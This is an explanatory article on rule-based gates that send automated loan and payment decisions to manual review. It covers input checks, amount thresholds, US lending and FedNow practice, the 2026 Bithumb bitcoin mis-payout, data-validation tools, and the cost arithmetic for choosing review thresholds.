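# Input checks and amount thresholds for sending automated lending and payment decisions to manual review

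## What the gate does in a lending or payment system

Many lenders and payment firms let software decide routine cases. For a loan application, a program estimates how likely the borrower is to default, and if the estimate is low enough, the lender sends the money before any employee has looked at the file. The firm applies fixed rules, called the gate, to determine whether an automated decision takes effect, stops, or goes to a person. Sending a case to a person is called a referral. Manual review is the decision that follows, made on that single case by someone with authority to approve, change or refuse it.

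Most of the rules are simple, and a typical one compares a number with a limit. It is harder to decide where in the process each rule should run and what should happen to a case that breaks it.

### The path of one application

Take an applicant with a monthly income of €2,600 who asks for a loan of €8,000. The limits and scores below are illustrative.

The application reaches the lender as a record with named fields for the income, the amount, the length of the loan, a date of birth and an account number. The gate can act on this record before any model runs. Schema validation checks that the required fields are present and that each has the right type, format and permitted range, so it catches an income of minus 2,600. A cross-field check compares two or more values, so it can catch a conflict between values that are each valid on their own, such as a stated income of €2,600 a month and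 a bank account that shows a salary of €1,700.

The gate then compares the amount with a threshold, above which the software may not settle a case alone. A threshold of €5,000 would send the request for €8,000 to a person, however good the applicant's history, while a threshold of €10,000 would let it pass. The rule is deliberately crude. It ignores who the applicant is so that the limit holds even if everything the lender believes about the applicant is false.

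The gate can act again on the model's output. Suppose the model returns a 4% probability of default. One rule checks that the number is between 0 and 1 and belongs to this application. Other rules compare it with cutoffs. The lender might approve applications below 5%, refuse those above 20% and send those in between to manual review. A rule can also override a good score because of a fact the model left out.

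The last point of action is the referral itself. After a case leaves the automated path, rules still determine which employee receives it, how large a loan that employee may approve and how long the case may wait. They also keep the payout locked while it waits. Designers can easily neglect these rules because a person is now in charge, but the referral offers no protection if the case is approved automatically when the time limit expires.

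A lender can instead check the amount after calculating the score, and should check it again if anyone changes it during the process.

### What the model contributes, and why rules stand beside it

A predictive model turns the record into an estimate, usually the probability that a borrower will default or that a payment is fraudulent. For example, US lenders use Desktop Underwriter to assess mortgages they want to sell to Fannie Mae, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans. According to Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), the system uses the risk factors in an application to estimate the probability that the loan will become seriously delinquent. The policy emphasizes the cumulative effect of those factors, which a list of separate limits captures badly because a small down payment may be harmless in one application and alarming in another.

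Fixed rules have other merits. They are predictable: the same record always gives the same result, and an employee can work it out beforehand with a pencil. An auditor can read them and replay old cases against them. They also bound the loss from one case, which takes a little arithmetic to see. The expected loss on a loan is

expected loss = *p* × *s* × *A*

where *p* is the probability of default, *s* the share of the loan that the lender fails to recover after a default, and *A* the amount. With *p* = 4%, nothing recovered and €8,000 lent, that comes to €320. If the model is wrong and the true probability is 40%, the expected loss is €3,200, and the lender may not find out for a year. An amount threshold does nothing to correct *p*. It caps *A*, so that no single automatic approval can lose more principal than the threshold, whatever the model got wrong.

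The cap applies to each case separately, so a hundred bad approvals of €5,000 would still cost €500,000. A cumulative limit, which caps the total for one customer, account or recipient over a period, would stop most of them if they all went to the same customer, but not if each went to a different customer.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) divides the work in much the same way for systems that join a language model to a rule engine. The model handles language and ambiguity, and the rules handle whatever someone must be able to guarantee, audit or explain. The paper is about text, not credit scoring, but one of its design principles applies directly to lending. It treats a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and a logical "unknown" as four separate results. A lender should likewise distinguish a missing score from a bad one,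 so that an applicant is not refused because a server was down.

US bank regulators also separate models from rules. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies and meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use. A plain instruction to refer everything above €5,000 therefore falls outside the guidance. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a limit that the bank derived from a statistical estimate of losses. A bank would still be unwise to conclude that its gate needs no testing, since the agencies mention limits on a model's use as a possible control when a bank must start using a model before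 validating it.

### Approval, refusal and referral in US auto lending

With a gate in place, an application can be automatically approved, automatically refused or referred for manual review. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes this process in US car lending, drawing partly on lenders' prospectuses.

About 90% of US car loans start at the dealer. Once the buyer agrees to a price, the dealer's finance agent electronically sends several lenders a credit application with the buyer's address, monthly income, housing costs and Social Security number, the details of the car and the proposed terms. Each lender generally obtains a report from one of the three national credit bureaus, which normally includes a FICO score, the standard US credit score. Many lenders add a score of their own. An automated process then evaluates combinations of factors, such as the credit scores, the loan relative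 to the car's value, the monthly payment and total debt relative to income, and the car's age and mileage. Many combinations can lead to automatic approval, and a clean credit history with a sound deal usually does. Applications are usually refused automatically if the buyer has a poor credit record or heavy debts, or if the loan is very large for the car.

A case goes to a credit analyst if its credit terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if its data are incomplete or inconsistent, as when the Social Security number and the address do not match. When the terms are outside the limits, the analyst judges the risk. When the data are inconsistent, the analyst often has to phone someone, possibly the dealer, to settle the facts before judging the case.

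The analyst forms that opinion without seeing all the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. He or she applies the lender's guidelines and professional judgement to the application, the bureau data, the debt ratios and the borrower's past dealings with the lender. This arrangement has some merit, since an analyst who cannot see all of the algorithm's reasoning cannot simply copy it. However, the analyst may spend time on parts of the file that were never in doubt.

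An analyst can also do things that the automated path Khoei describes does not. A past bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, but an analyst can see that the borrower has since recovered. An analyst can find a stated income implausible for the occupation and ask for documents. An analyst can also approve a loan with conditions, such as a guarantor, a larger down payment or a cheaper car, and might offer €6,000 to the applicant who wants €8,000.

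Lenders differ widely in how much they automate. In Khoei's data, Capital One, Ford Credit and several others rely almost entirely on automated decisions, while Fifth Third Bank uses only manual ones. Nissan Finance underwrites more than half of its loans manually, although GM Financial, a similar business, automates far more. The data cover only loans that lenders made and bundled into publicly traded securities, so they don't include applications the software refused.

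They do show traces of the cutoffs. At Nissan, the chance that a loan went through automatically jumps by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance arm, it jumps by 20 points at 660 and by 24 at 700. The credit score must be one condition among several, because a cutoff that decided the outcome alone would raise the chance from 0 to 100 percent. This fits the many combinations described above.

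Every such cutoff produces two kinds of error: missed cases, which are bad cases that the gate lets through automatically, and needless referrals, which are good cases that take up an analyst's time. For a given set of rules, moving a cutoff generally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The balance between them also changes over time. Khoei found that after the pandemic began, defaults on automatically approved loans rose relative to those on manually approved loans. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the world changes and a model's past data no longer describe present cases.

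### Accept and refer in US mortgage lending

Car lenders may use any system they like, but mortgage lenders mostly use standard ones, in which an unfavourable result is a referral rather than a refusal.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the US housing department (HUD) that insures home loans, has a scoring algorithm, TOTAL, that returns "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, Accept means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions, and Refer means that an approved underwriter must assess it. The lender may not accept or deny a loan on TOTAL's assessment alone.

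The exceptions are fixed rules applied to a model's output. FHA's training slides *Manual Underwriting of the Borrower* (2016) list facts that send a loan to manual underwriting even after an Accept, including a bankruptcy discharge within the past two years, a fall of more than 20% in business income, and $1,000 or more in disputed accounts with a bad payment record. The last works like an amount threshold, but it measures disputed debt instead of the loan. The figures may have changed since 2016, but HUD still provides for such downgrades.

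Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter returns "Refer with Caution" for loans that it rates as too risky. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) says the lender should then check the data, look for errors in the credit report and ask whether special circumstances explain the bad entries. If a corrected file gets the same result, the lender may still underwrite the loan manually, provided the loan type allows it. Freddie Mac, the other large mortgage buyer, uses the label "Caution" and requires manual underwriting for loans that receive it. Its *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* says that this "is not rejection". According to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ*, for some near misses, lenders also receive a message that a reasonable change to income, down payment or reserves could make an Accept more likely.

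### An instant payment

Payments leave much less time. FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, moves money between banks within seconds at any hour. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) describe its checks. When a bank submits a payment, the service verifies the message's signature and format, checks that it is not a duplicate, and confirms that the amount is within the network's limit or the sending bank's own lower limit. It can also check the payment against a list of suspect accounts and against limits on the number or total value of payments from one account over a period. If a payment fails any of these checks, the service returns it to the sending bank with an error code.

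A payment that passes goes to the receiving bank, which can accept it, reject it or "accept without posting". The third option is a form of referral for a system in which payments can't be delayed. The money moves between the banks, but the receiving bank doesn't credit the recipient's account while it investigates. By midnight Eastern time on the next working day, the bank must report whether it has credited the customer, blocked the funds, rejected the payment or not yet finished investigating. If it rejects the payment at this stage, it must send the money back.

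If the receiving bank does not answer in time, the service rejects the payment. But if a fraud check takes too long, the service skips that check, logs a warning and carries on, and the payment may settle. The designer of a gate has to choose, for every rule, whether a delay stops the transaction or lets it continue. If the designer doesn't choose, the gate will do whatever the software happens to do.

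### Hard blocks, soft warnings and referrals

FedNow's cumulative limits are hard blocks, which the person or program submitting the case cannot override. The sending bank can change its own settings, but the customer cannot get past them. Hard blocks suit faults that no reviewer could resolve, such as a missing account number. They work less well for payments that are merely large, because some of the payments they stop are legitimate.

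A soft warning is an alert that the submitter can dismiss and continue. Desktop Underwriter produces several, which Fannie Mae calls "potential red flag" messages. They point to inconsistencies in the file but do not affect the underwriting recommendation, according to Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). One of them appears when a lender has resubmitted a loan unusually often, which may mean that someone is manipulating the data. That alert goes to the same lender that resubmitted the loan. Soft warnings are useful against honest mistakes, but for much else they depend on the reader acting in good faith.

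Unlike a hard block or a soft warning, a referral passes the decision to someone other than the submitter. If the applicant leaves the income field empty, a hard block should stop the form from going through. If the applicant types €26,000 as monthly income, a soft warning that asks for confirmation will catch most typing errors, though anyone who meant to overstate the figure will confirm it. If the income is €2,600 as stated and the €8,000 exceeds the amount threshold, the applicant has nothing to correct, and the case should go to an analyst.

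## Checking the input record

Bad decisions are easiest to stop before the model runs. The checks at this stage need a fixed order, partly because later checks depend on earlier ones. For example, a program cannot compare an income with a limit if the income field contains a word. Running the simple checks first also saves time and money. Testing the format of a date takes microseconds, while fetching salary payments from a bank may take several seconds and require a fee and the applicant's consent. There is no point in fetching them for an application without an account number.

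### The order of the checks

Schema validation comes first. It starts by checking that each field is filled in and has the right type, which catches an empty income field or an income of "two thousand". These checks don't catch a wrong value of the right type. The designer should keep an empty field distinct from a zero, because "debts unknown" and "no debts" call for different treatment.

The next step is to check the format of values that follow a fixed pattern. The date 03/04/1990 means 3 April in Paris and 4 March in Chicago, so the form should accept only one order of day, month and year. An IBAN, the account number that European banks use, contains two check digits calculated from the rest of the number. A program can use them to detect almost any mistyped character, but not to confirm that the account belongs to the right person.

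The permitted range excludes a borrower born in 1890 or a loan that runs for 900 years. The program can strictly enforce limits based on fact, but limits based on what is usual will exclude some valid records.

Next, the program has to establish the unit. An amount of 8,000 means €80 in a payment system that counts in cents and €8,000 in one that counts in euros, and a third system might count in yen. It is safest to give the unit its own field, reject any record that lacks it, and convert every amount into one unit on arrival. The range check should then run again, since limits chosen for euros don't suit amounts in yen. These steps catch missing and unsupported units, but not a supported unit that is wrong for the record.

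Cross-field checks look for values in the record that cannot all be true, such as a job start date earlier than the applicant's date of birth. They miss errors that are consistent with each other, including false values that a careful liar has chosen to be consistent.

Duplicates arise when a customer clicks twice or a computer resends a message after a timeout. If the form gives each application an identifier, the program can return the earlier result for a repeat instead of paying out a second loan. Without a shared identifier, it has to compare names, birth dates and amounts, which works only once those fields are clean. Such a match is weak evidence of a duplicate on its own, because people sometimes make two identical payments in a day.

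The comparison with an outside record comes last because it is the slowest check. It is also the most informative, because it is a cross-field check in which the submitter did not supply the second value.

### A rule set for the €8,000 loan

A short rule set for the applicant who earns €2,600 a month and wants to borrow €8,000 might look like this. The limits are illustrative. "Income" means take-home pay, so that the lender can compare it with deposits in the applicant's bank account.

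| Order | Rule | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, amount, loan length, date of birth and account number are present, and the first three are numbers | Ask again |
| 2 | The date of birth is a real date, written year first, and the IBAN's check digits are correct | Ask again |
| 3 | Monthly income is between €0 and €50,000, the amount between €500 and €25,000, the length between 6 and 84 months | Ask again |
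| 4 | The currency is the euro and the income period is "month" | Ask again |
| 5 | An applicant who is employed has named an employer and stated an income above zero | Ask again |
| 6 | The same person has not applied for the same amount in the past seven days | Return the earlier result if the identifier matches, otherwise refer |
| 7 | Stated income is within 20% of the middle one of the last three monthly salary payments | Ask once, then refer |

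Suppose the applicant types a year's income, €31,200, into the monthly field. The value is a number between 0 and 50,000, so it passes rules 1 and 3. It also passes rule 4, because the form supplies the word "month". Rules 2, 5 and 6 don't address the mistake. Without rule 7, the model would use twelve times the applicant's real income. The loan equals about three months of that real income, but the model would calculate it as about one week's.

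Rule 7 stops the €31,200 entry because, with salary payments of €2,600, the rule accepts only amounts from €2,080 to €3,120.

A lower ceiling in rule 3 would help less than one might expect. If the true monthly income is *m* and the ceiling is *C*, the range check catches the slip only when

12 × *m* > *C*

A ceiling of €50,000 on monthly income catches an annual figure entered by mistake only if the applicant earns more than €4,167 a month. To catch the same mistake by someone who earns €1,000 a month, the lender would need a ceiling below €12,000, and the form would then query everyone who really earns more than that each month. This may be acceptable if the form only asks a question, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a loan.

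The salary comparison also has gaps. Using the median of three payments removes the effect of a single bonus, but a self-employed applicant has no salary payments, and someone who started work last week may not have any yet. The program should record these results as "unknown", separately from failures, as Handschuh and colleagues recommend for rule engines. The rules also can't detect when every input value is correct but the model's assessment of the borrower is wrong.

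### The Bithumb payout of 6 February 2026

A payment firm can usually use the balance of the account the money comes from as an outside record. Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, did not compare a payout with that balance.

At about 7 p.m. on 6 February 2026, a Bithumb employee distributing prizes from a promotion entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, the company meant to give 249 of the 695 participants between 2,000 and 50,000 won each, a total of 620,000 won (a little over $400). The system credited 620,000 bitcoins, worth about 61 trillion won (more than $40 billion). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) reported that the average winner received about 2,490 bitcoins and one received 50,000.

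Bithumb did not have these coins. At the end of September 2025 it held 42,619 bitcoins for customers and 175 of its own, according to *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges* (Jin, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Financial watchdog moves to fully investigate Bithumb after Bitcoin mishap* (2026) put its holdings around the time of the error at roughly 46,000. The payout was possible because exchanges of this type keep customers' balances in an internal ledger and do not write each trade to the blockchain. The new coins were only ledger entries, but the winners could sell them to other customers.

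Bithumb noticed the error at 7:20 and froze the affected accounts at 7:35, according to *Bithumb promises payback to users hit by system mishap* (Yoon, 2026). Meanwhile, the price of bitcoin on the exchange fell by as much as 16% within a minute or two, and about 30 customers had holdings forcibly liquidated.

Ordinary schema validation would have passed the payout, since 620,000 is a positive number and bitcoin is a unit the exchange handles every day. Comparing the total payout with the exchange's holdings of 42,619 bitcoins would have stopped it, but comparing each prize separately would have blocked only the very largest. Even a check on the total would have let through a mistaken payout of 40,000 bitcoins if it counted everything in custody. Nearly all those coins belonged to customers, and prizes should come out of the company's own 175. A separate account holding only the prize money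 would have been safer still, because it would have contained no bitcoin.

Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, conceded most of this in parliament on 11 February. According to ZDNet Korea's *빗썸 "비트코인 보유·지급량 체크 시스템 작동 안해"* (2026), Lee admitted that the system did not compare the amount to be paid with the amount held, and that the promotion had no account of its own. Bithumb had previously required several people to approve a payout, but lost that step when it upgraded its operating software. As a result, one junior employee could approve a payout alone, as 경향신문 reported in *빗썸 ‘코인 오지급’ 사고, 두 차례 더 있었다*. The newspaper also reported that regulators had examined Bithumb six times between 2021 and 2025 without finding the weakness. Bithumb had made two earlier mispayments, which Lee described as very small.

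Unit errors of this kind also happen outside cryptocurrency. A Citigroup trader made a similar one in 2022 when entering an order. A closer precedent came in 2018, when a Samsung Securities employee paying a staff dividend entered shares instead of won, which created shares that did not exist.

In a notice of 8 February carried by Digital Today, Bithumb said it had immediately taken back 99.7% of the coins and had used its own assets to cover the other 1,788, which recipients had already sold. South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced that Bithumb had also recovered about 93% of what recipients had sold, according to Financial News (2026). Bithumb sued four users for the rest. *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026) reported that Bithumb had won three of the cases by late November and that the court was due to rule on the largest, for about 430 million won, in January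 2027. Compensation to users came to about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

That cost is small for a $40 billion mistake because most of the coins never left Bithumb's own ledger, so the company could reverse the entries. Other firms can't count on losing so little, since a bank can't reverse an instant payment it has already sent to another bank.

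The regulators' response extended beyond Bithumb. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), published on 6 April, reported that three of the five large exchanges compared their ledgers with their actual holdings only once every 24 hours, and that most had inadequate controls over payouts that staff enter by hand. 채 (2026), in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, reports that four of the five did not automatically compare a payout with the plan for it, and that at four a single person could approve a payout.

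The Commission set out the following requirements:

- an automatic check that blocks a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the plan
- separate accounts for high-risk payouts such as prizes
- a cross-check by a third party when staff enter a payment
- levels of approval that depend on the amount
- a comparison of ledger and holdings every five minutes, with criteria for halting trading automatically if the gap is large
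- verification by an outside accounting firm every month instead of every quarter

The check against the plan would most directly have prevented the February error. The five-minute comparison would only have revealed it sooner, perhaps at 7:05 instead of 7:20. Even that could have been too late, since the price fell within a minute or two once people started selling. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service told parliament that five minutes was a very long time. By October all five exchanges were making the comparison at least every five minutes, and Bithumb every two, according to 임 (2026), in *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소 [크립토브리핑]*. The supervisor was then still preparing its penalty for Bithumb.

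### Rules written by hand and rules inferred from data

A lender may depend on feeds from credit bureaus, banks and its own older systems, which arrive in large batches with hundreds of columns. Engineers check these batches with data unit tests, sets of constraints that a program evaluates before any other software uses the data. A constraint might require that at least 99% of the loans above €5,000 have an employer's name. If a batch breaks any constraint, it fails the whole test.

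Engineers can write the constraints by hand, but *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes this as tedious work that usually covers only some of the columns. Engineers also tend to add constraints after something breaks, each to catch that particular fault. Alternatively, a tool such as Amazon's Deequ or Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can compute statistics on a sample of past data and infer constraints from them, though engineers normally have to edit the results.

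Inferred constraints tend to be too strict about some things and too loose about others, because the tool infers them only from a sample. A rare but legitimate value may be missing from the sample, and the tool then forbids it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a travel company whose inferred test rejects a batch of bookings over the location "GER" and the guest category 3, although both are valid and the company's programs can handle them. The same test passes a batch in which a completed booking has no email address, and the program that sends out discounts crashes. The tool had not inferred a condition linking two columns, that completed bookings need an email address even though other bookings don't.

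The same thing could easily happen with loans. If nobody in the sample earns more than €9,400 a month, a maximum inferred from it may exclude a surgeon who earns €12,000. If the sample includes students with no income, zero will count as normal, even if a later program divides the loan by the income.

A large number of constraints makes a test stricter than any one of them. Suppose each constraint wrongly fails 1% of good batches, independently of the others. The share of good batches that fail at least one of *n* constraints is then

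1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Deequ produced an average of 67 constraints per test, and the formula gives 49% for *n* = 67. The same calculation applies to a gate that checks honest applicants against 67 rules.

PrismaDV, which Chen and colleagues built, takes account of the programs that will use the data. It first computes statistics on a sample. A language model then reads a program's code to find which columns the program uses, alone or together, and the assumptions the code relies on about them. The model writes these assumptions in plain language and turns them into constraints. PrismaDV then discards any constraint that does not run or that the sample violates.

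To test it, the team used a language model to prepare 60 data-processing programs for five datasets and checked the results by hand. They made 25 corrupted batches of each dataset and ran every program on its dataset's batches, which gave 1,500 cases. In 827 of them, the corruption didn't harm the program, so a good test should pass the batch. In the other 673, the program crashed or one of its assumptions failed.

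| Source of the test | Harmless cases rejected (of 827) | Harmful cases passed (of 673) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| GPT-5, prompted once without examples | 752 (91%) | 12 (2%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 (33%) | 140 (21%) |

Chen and colleagues rank PrismaDV with GPT-5 first. A lender might well disagree, because that version let through 45% of the harmful cases, more than either of the older tools. The version with Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost as many errors, 416 against 417, but far fewer of them were missed harmful cases. It is the better choice for anyone who loses more from a miss than from a false alarm.

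These rates would not carry over directly to daily use, because every batch in the experiment contained deliberate errors, some of them harmless, while most real batches are probably clean. The language models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A more basic limit is that PrismaDV derives its constraints from what the code assumes, so it can't be relied on to supply a rule that the programmers never thought of. Bithumb's payout system, for example, did not compare payouts with holdings, so PrismaDV would have had no such check to find.

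One observation in the paper also applies to rules written by hand. If a constraint fails but the program then works correctly, the failure was a false alarm. The outcome shows very little about whether a constraint is useful when the constraint passes. An engineer who wants to shorten a long list of rules should therefore count how many of each rule's failures coincided with a real problem.

### What to do when a check fails

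A failed check means only that the record may be wrong. The software can then reject the record, ask the submitter again, send the case to manual review, or fill in a default value and continue.

Rejecting an invalid record works well when another computer system sent it, because an error code that identifies the faulty field lets engineers fix the problem. But rejection is harsh on a customer who has mistyped a date. The lender should at least record such a case as "not processed", so that the error does not look like a refusal of credit.

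Asking the submitter again takes little effort, and it works when they know the right answer and want to give it. The form could display a message that €31,200 looks like a yearly figure and request the monthly one. It should not divide by twelve without asking, however likely that explanation is, because the lender would then be assessing a figure nobody had stated. Once the applicant has corrected the field, all the checks should run again, since the new value may break a different rule. The lender should also keep the old values. One correction is normal, but trying five incomes until the form accepts one is a reason to refer the case.

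Some conflicts in the input record need manual review because the software cannot resolve them. If an applicant states an income of €2,600 but their bank account shows €1,700, they may be exaggerating or may have a second job that pays into another account. The analyst will need less time if the file shows which rule failed and both values.

Filling a missing field with a default value keeps applications moving but can hide the missing data from later checks. Suppose a credit bureau's server fails for an hour, and the lender's software enters zero wherever it receives no figure for existing debts. An applicant with an income of €2,600 who already pays €900 a month on other loans now appears to have no debts. The model might put the probability of default at 4% instead of 12%. This lender approves automatically only below 5%, so the application is approved automatically instead of being referred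 for manual review. The same may happen to other applicants during that hour. Later checks will not catch the error, because zero is present, numeric, within range and plausible. The record would have failed the first check if the software had left the field empty.

Replacing a missing income with the average for all customers is hardly safer. It overstates the income of applicants who earn less than the average, and they have the most reason to leave the field blank.

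Default values do less harm when they are visible. The lender can store "missing" as a separate value and train the model on records that contain it. It can also run the model twice, once with the most favourable plausible figure and once with the least favourable. If both results fall below 5%, the loan can go ahead without the missing figure. If monthly debt payments of €0 give 4% and payments of €1,500 give 18%, the decision depends on the missing figure, and someone should find it.

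## Choosing the amount above which a person decides

Even if an application's input record is sound, the applicant may request more money than the software should lend without human review. The thresholds in the examples so far, €5,000 and €10,000, were arbitrary. A lender can calculate a better threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the losses it prevents.

### The break-even amount

When the software is about to approve a loan, the lender can let the approval go ahead or send the case to a person for review first. Six figures determine which option costs less. The values below are illustrative.

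| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the case is bad | 2% |
| *L* | share of the amount lost if it is bad | 60% |
| *d* | share of bad cases that review catches | 50% |
| *c* | cost of one review | €40 |
| *f* | share of good cases that review wrongly refuses | 0% or 5% |
| *m* | profit margin on a good case, as a share of the amount | 4% |

*L* is the same quantity as *s* in the earlier formula for expected loss.

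A review of a loan of amount *A* prevents a loss if the loan is bad and the analyst notices. The chance of both is *pd*, and the lender then keeps an amount *LA* that it would have lost, so the expected saving is *pLdA*. Review also costs the lender some good business. With probability (1 − *p*)*f*, the loan is good and the analyst refuses it anyway, which forgoes a profit of *mA*. The lender pays *c* whatever the analyst decides. Review therefore pays when

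*A* × (*pLd* − (1 − *p*)*fm*) > *c*

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives the threshold:

break-even amount = *c* / (*pLd* − (1 − *p*)*fm*)

The division gives a usable threshold only if the bracket is positive. If it is zero or negative, analysts turn away at least as much profit as they prevent in losses. This holds for loans of any size, because both sums grow in proportion to the amount.

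If analysts never refuse a good loan, *f* is 0 and the bracket is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.006. Review then saves an expected €6 for each €1,000 of a loan, and the threshold is €40 / 0.006, or about €6,670. The €8,000 loan from the earlier examples is above this threshold, and reviewing it saves €48 on average at a cost of €40.

If analysts refuse 5% of good loans, the bracket shrinks by 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00196, to 0.00404, and the threshold rises to about €9,900. Reviewing the €8,000 loan then brings in €32 on average but still costs €40, so the software should approve it without review. A lender can easily overlook this error rate because applicants who would have repaid but didn't get the loan never appear in its accounts.

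The threshold is just as sensitive to the analysts' skill at finding bad loans. If they catch 25% of them instead of 50%, with *f* still at 5%, the threshold rises from €9,900 to about €38,500. A lender that has never measured *d* and *f* doesn't know whether its threshold should be €7,000 or €40,000, and it can only measure them by studying its own reviews. The cost *c* is easier to find and has a milder effect, since doubling it only doubles the threshold. It should include the analyst's pay and the business lost when applicants go to a competitor while they wait.

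The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for loans of every size. If people who don't intend to repay ask for larger sums, *p* is higher for large loans, and the threshold should be lower than the average default rate suggests. A lender can check this assumption by calculating the default rate for each band of amounts.

### A threshold that varies with risk

If a safer group of applicants has a default rate of only 0.5%, and *f* stays at 5% and *m* at 4%, review saves 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0015 per euro but loses 0.995 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00199 in profit, so it isn't worthwhile for a loan of any size. On a loan of €100,000, it would save €150 in bad debts, lose €199 in profit from good loans and cost another €40. With these figures, *p* has to exceed about 0.66% before any loan is worth reviewing.

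A single threshold is therefore wrong for most applicants. It wastes analysts' time on large, safe loans and lets smaller, riskier ones through without review. A lender that already calculates each applicant's probability of default can use it in the formula instead of the average.

At higher risks, the calculation changes because the software would no longer approve the loan by itself. Approving without review earns (1 − *p*)*m* − *pL* per euro, which is positive only while *p* is below *m* / (*m* + *L*), here 6.25%. Above that, the software should refuse, and a review can only help by rescuing good loans. It rescues a share 1 − *f* of them but also approves a share 1 − *d* of the bad ones, so its value per euro is

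(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*m* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Dividing *c* by this value gives the break-even amount on the refusal side.

| Chance of default | Best decision without review | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | approve | no amount |
| 1% | approve | €39,200 |
| 2% | approve | €9,900 |
| 4% | approve | €3,970 |
| 6.25% | either | €2,370 |
| 8% | refuse | €3,650 |
| 10% | refuse | €9,520 |
| 12% | refuse | no amount |

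The threshold is lowest at the chance of default where the lender is indifferent between approving and refusing, since an analyst's opinion is most likely to change the decision there. It rises as the chance of default moves away from that point in either direction. For a loan of €3,000, review is worth its cost only if the chance of default is between about 5.1% and 7.3%. For €8,000 the range is 2.3% to 9.8%, and for €25,000 it is 1.2% to 10.8%.

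The applicant in the first example, who asked for €8,000 and scored 4%, falls inside the range and should go to an analyst. With a threshold of €9,900, calculated from the average risk of 2%, the loan would have gone through without review.

The lender in that example referred every loan between 5% and 20%, but with these figures no loan above about 11% is worth reviewing, because analysts who miss half of the bad loans would approve too many of them. If they caught 80% of the bad loans, the limit would be about 24%, and a cutoff of 20% would be reasonable for large loans. The right upper cutoff depends mostly on how good the lender's analysts are.

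### Amount against uncertainty

Research on when software should refer a case to a person has mostly ignored amounts and focused on how uncertain the model is. The classic example is Chow's reject rule. Suppose that every wrong decision costs the same, that a referral costs a fraction *r* of that, and that the reviewer is always right. Let *p* be the probability that one of two possible answers is correct. If the model decides alone, it picks the likelier answer, so its probability of error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The case should go to a person when this probability exceeds *r*. If *r* is 10%, the software decides cases where *p* is below 10% or above 90% and refers the rest.

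*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a fixed number of reviews. A lender that wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should review the cases closest to 50%, where a perfect reviewer corrects the most errors.

A loan decision is hardest when the applicant's probability of default is 6.25%, the figure in the table. A default costs 60% of the loan and a good loan earns 4%, so an applicant with a 50% chance of default is a clear refusal. Approving and refusing are equally good on average when the probability of default equals the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the sum of the costs of both errors, which is 4 / (4 + 60).

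Even with the prices corrected, Chow's rule ignores the amount. With *r* at 10%, it sends a €500 request with a 30% chance of default to an analyst, but not a €25,000 request with a 4% chance. Refusing the €500 request outright gives up at most €14 in expected profit, so a €40 review would lose money. Reviewing the €25,000 request would bring in about €250.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) weights the two errors separately. In its main tests, missing a bad case has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1. Its rule relies on conformal prediction, which turns a model's score into a set of plausible answers. The method uses past cases to set how poorly an answer must fit to be excluded, so that the set contains the true answer 90% of the time. For a loan, the set can contain "good", "bad", both or neither.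 The software acts when the set contains a single answer and refers the loan to a person when it contains both or neither.

The 90% is an average over all cases, so when bad cases are rare, a method can reach it while failing on nearly all of them. On 15 public datasets, the standard method's sets contained the true answer for only 30.5% of the cases in the rarer class. When Singh and colleagues calculated the limits separately for each class, the figure rose to 92.2%. With a review cost of 0.5, their full referral rule had an average cost per case of 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a single cutoff tuned to the two error costs, without any referral. The gain was smaller, at 13.6%, on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan.

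A lender should be cautious about relying on these savings. The full rule sent an average of 72% of cases to manual review across all datasets and models. The savings also disappear once reviewers decide about 18% of cases wrongly, and analysts who miss half of the bad loans are wrong far more often than that on the loans where mistakes are expensive.

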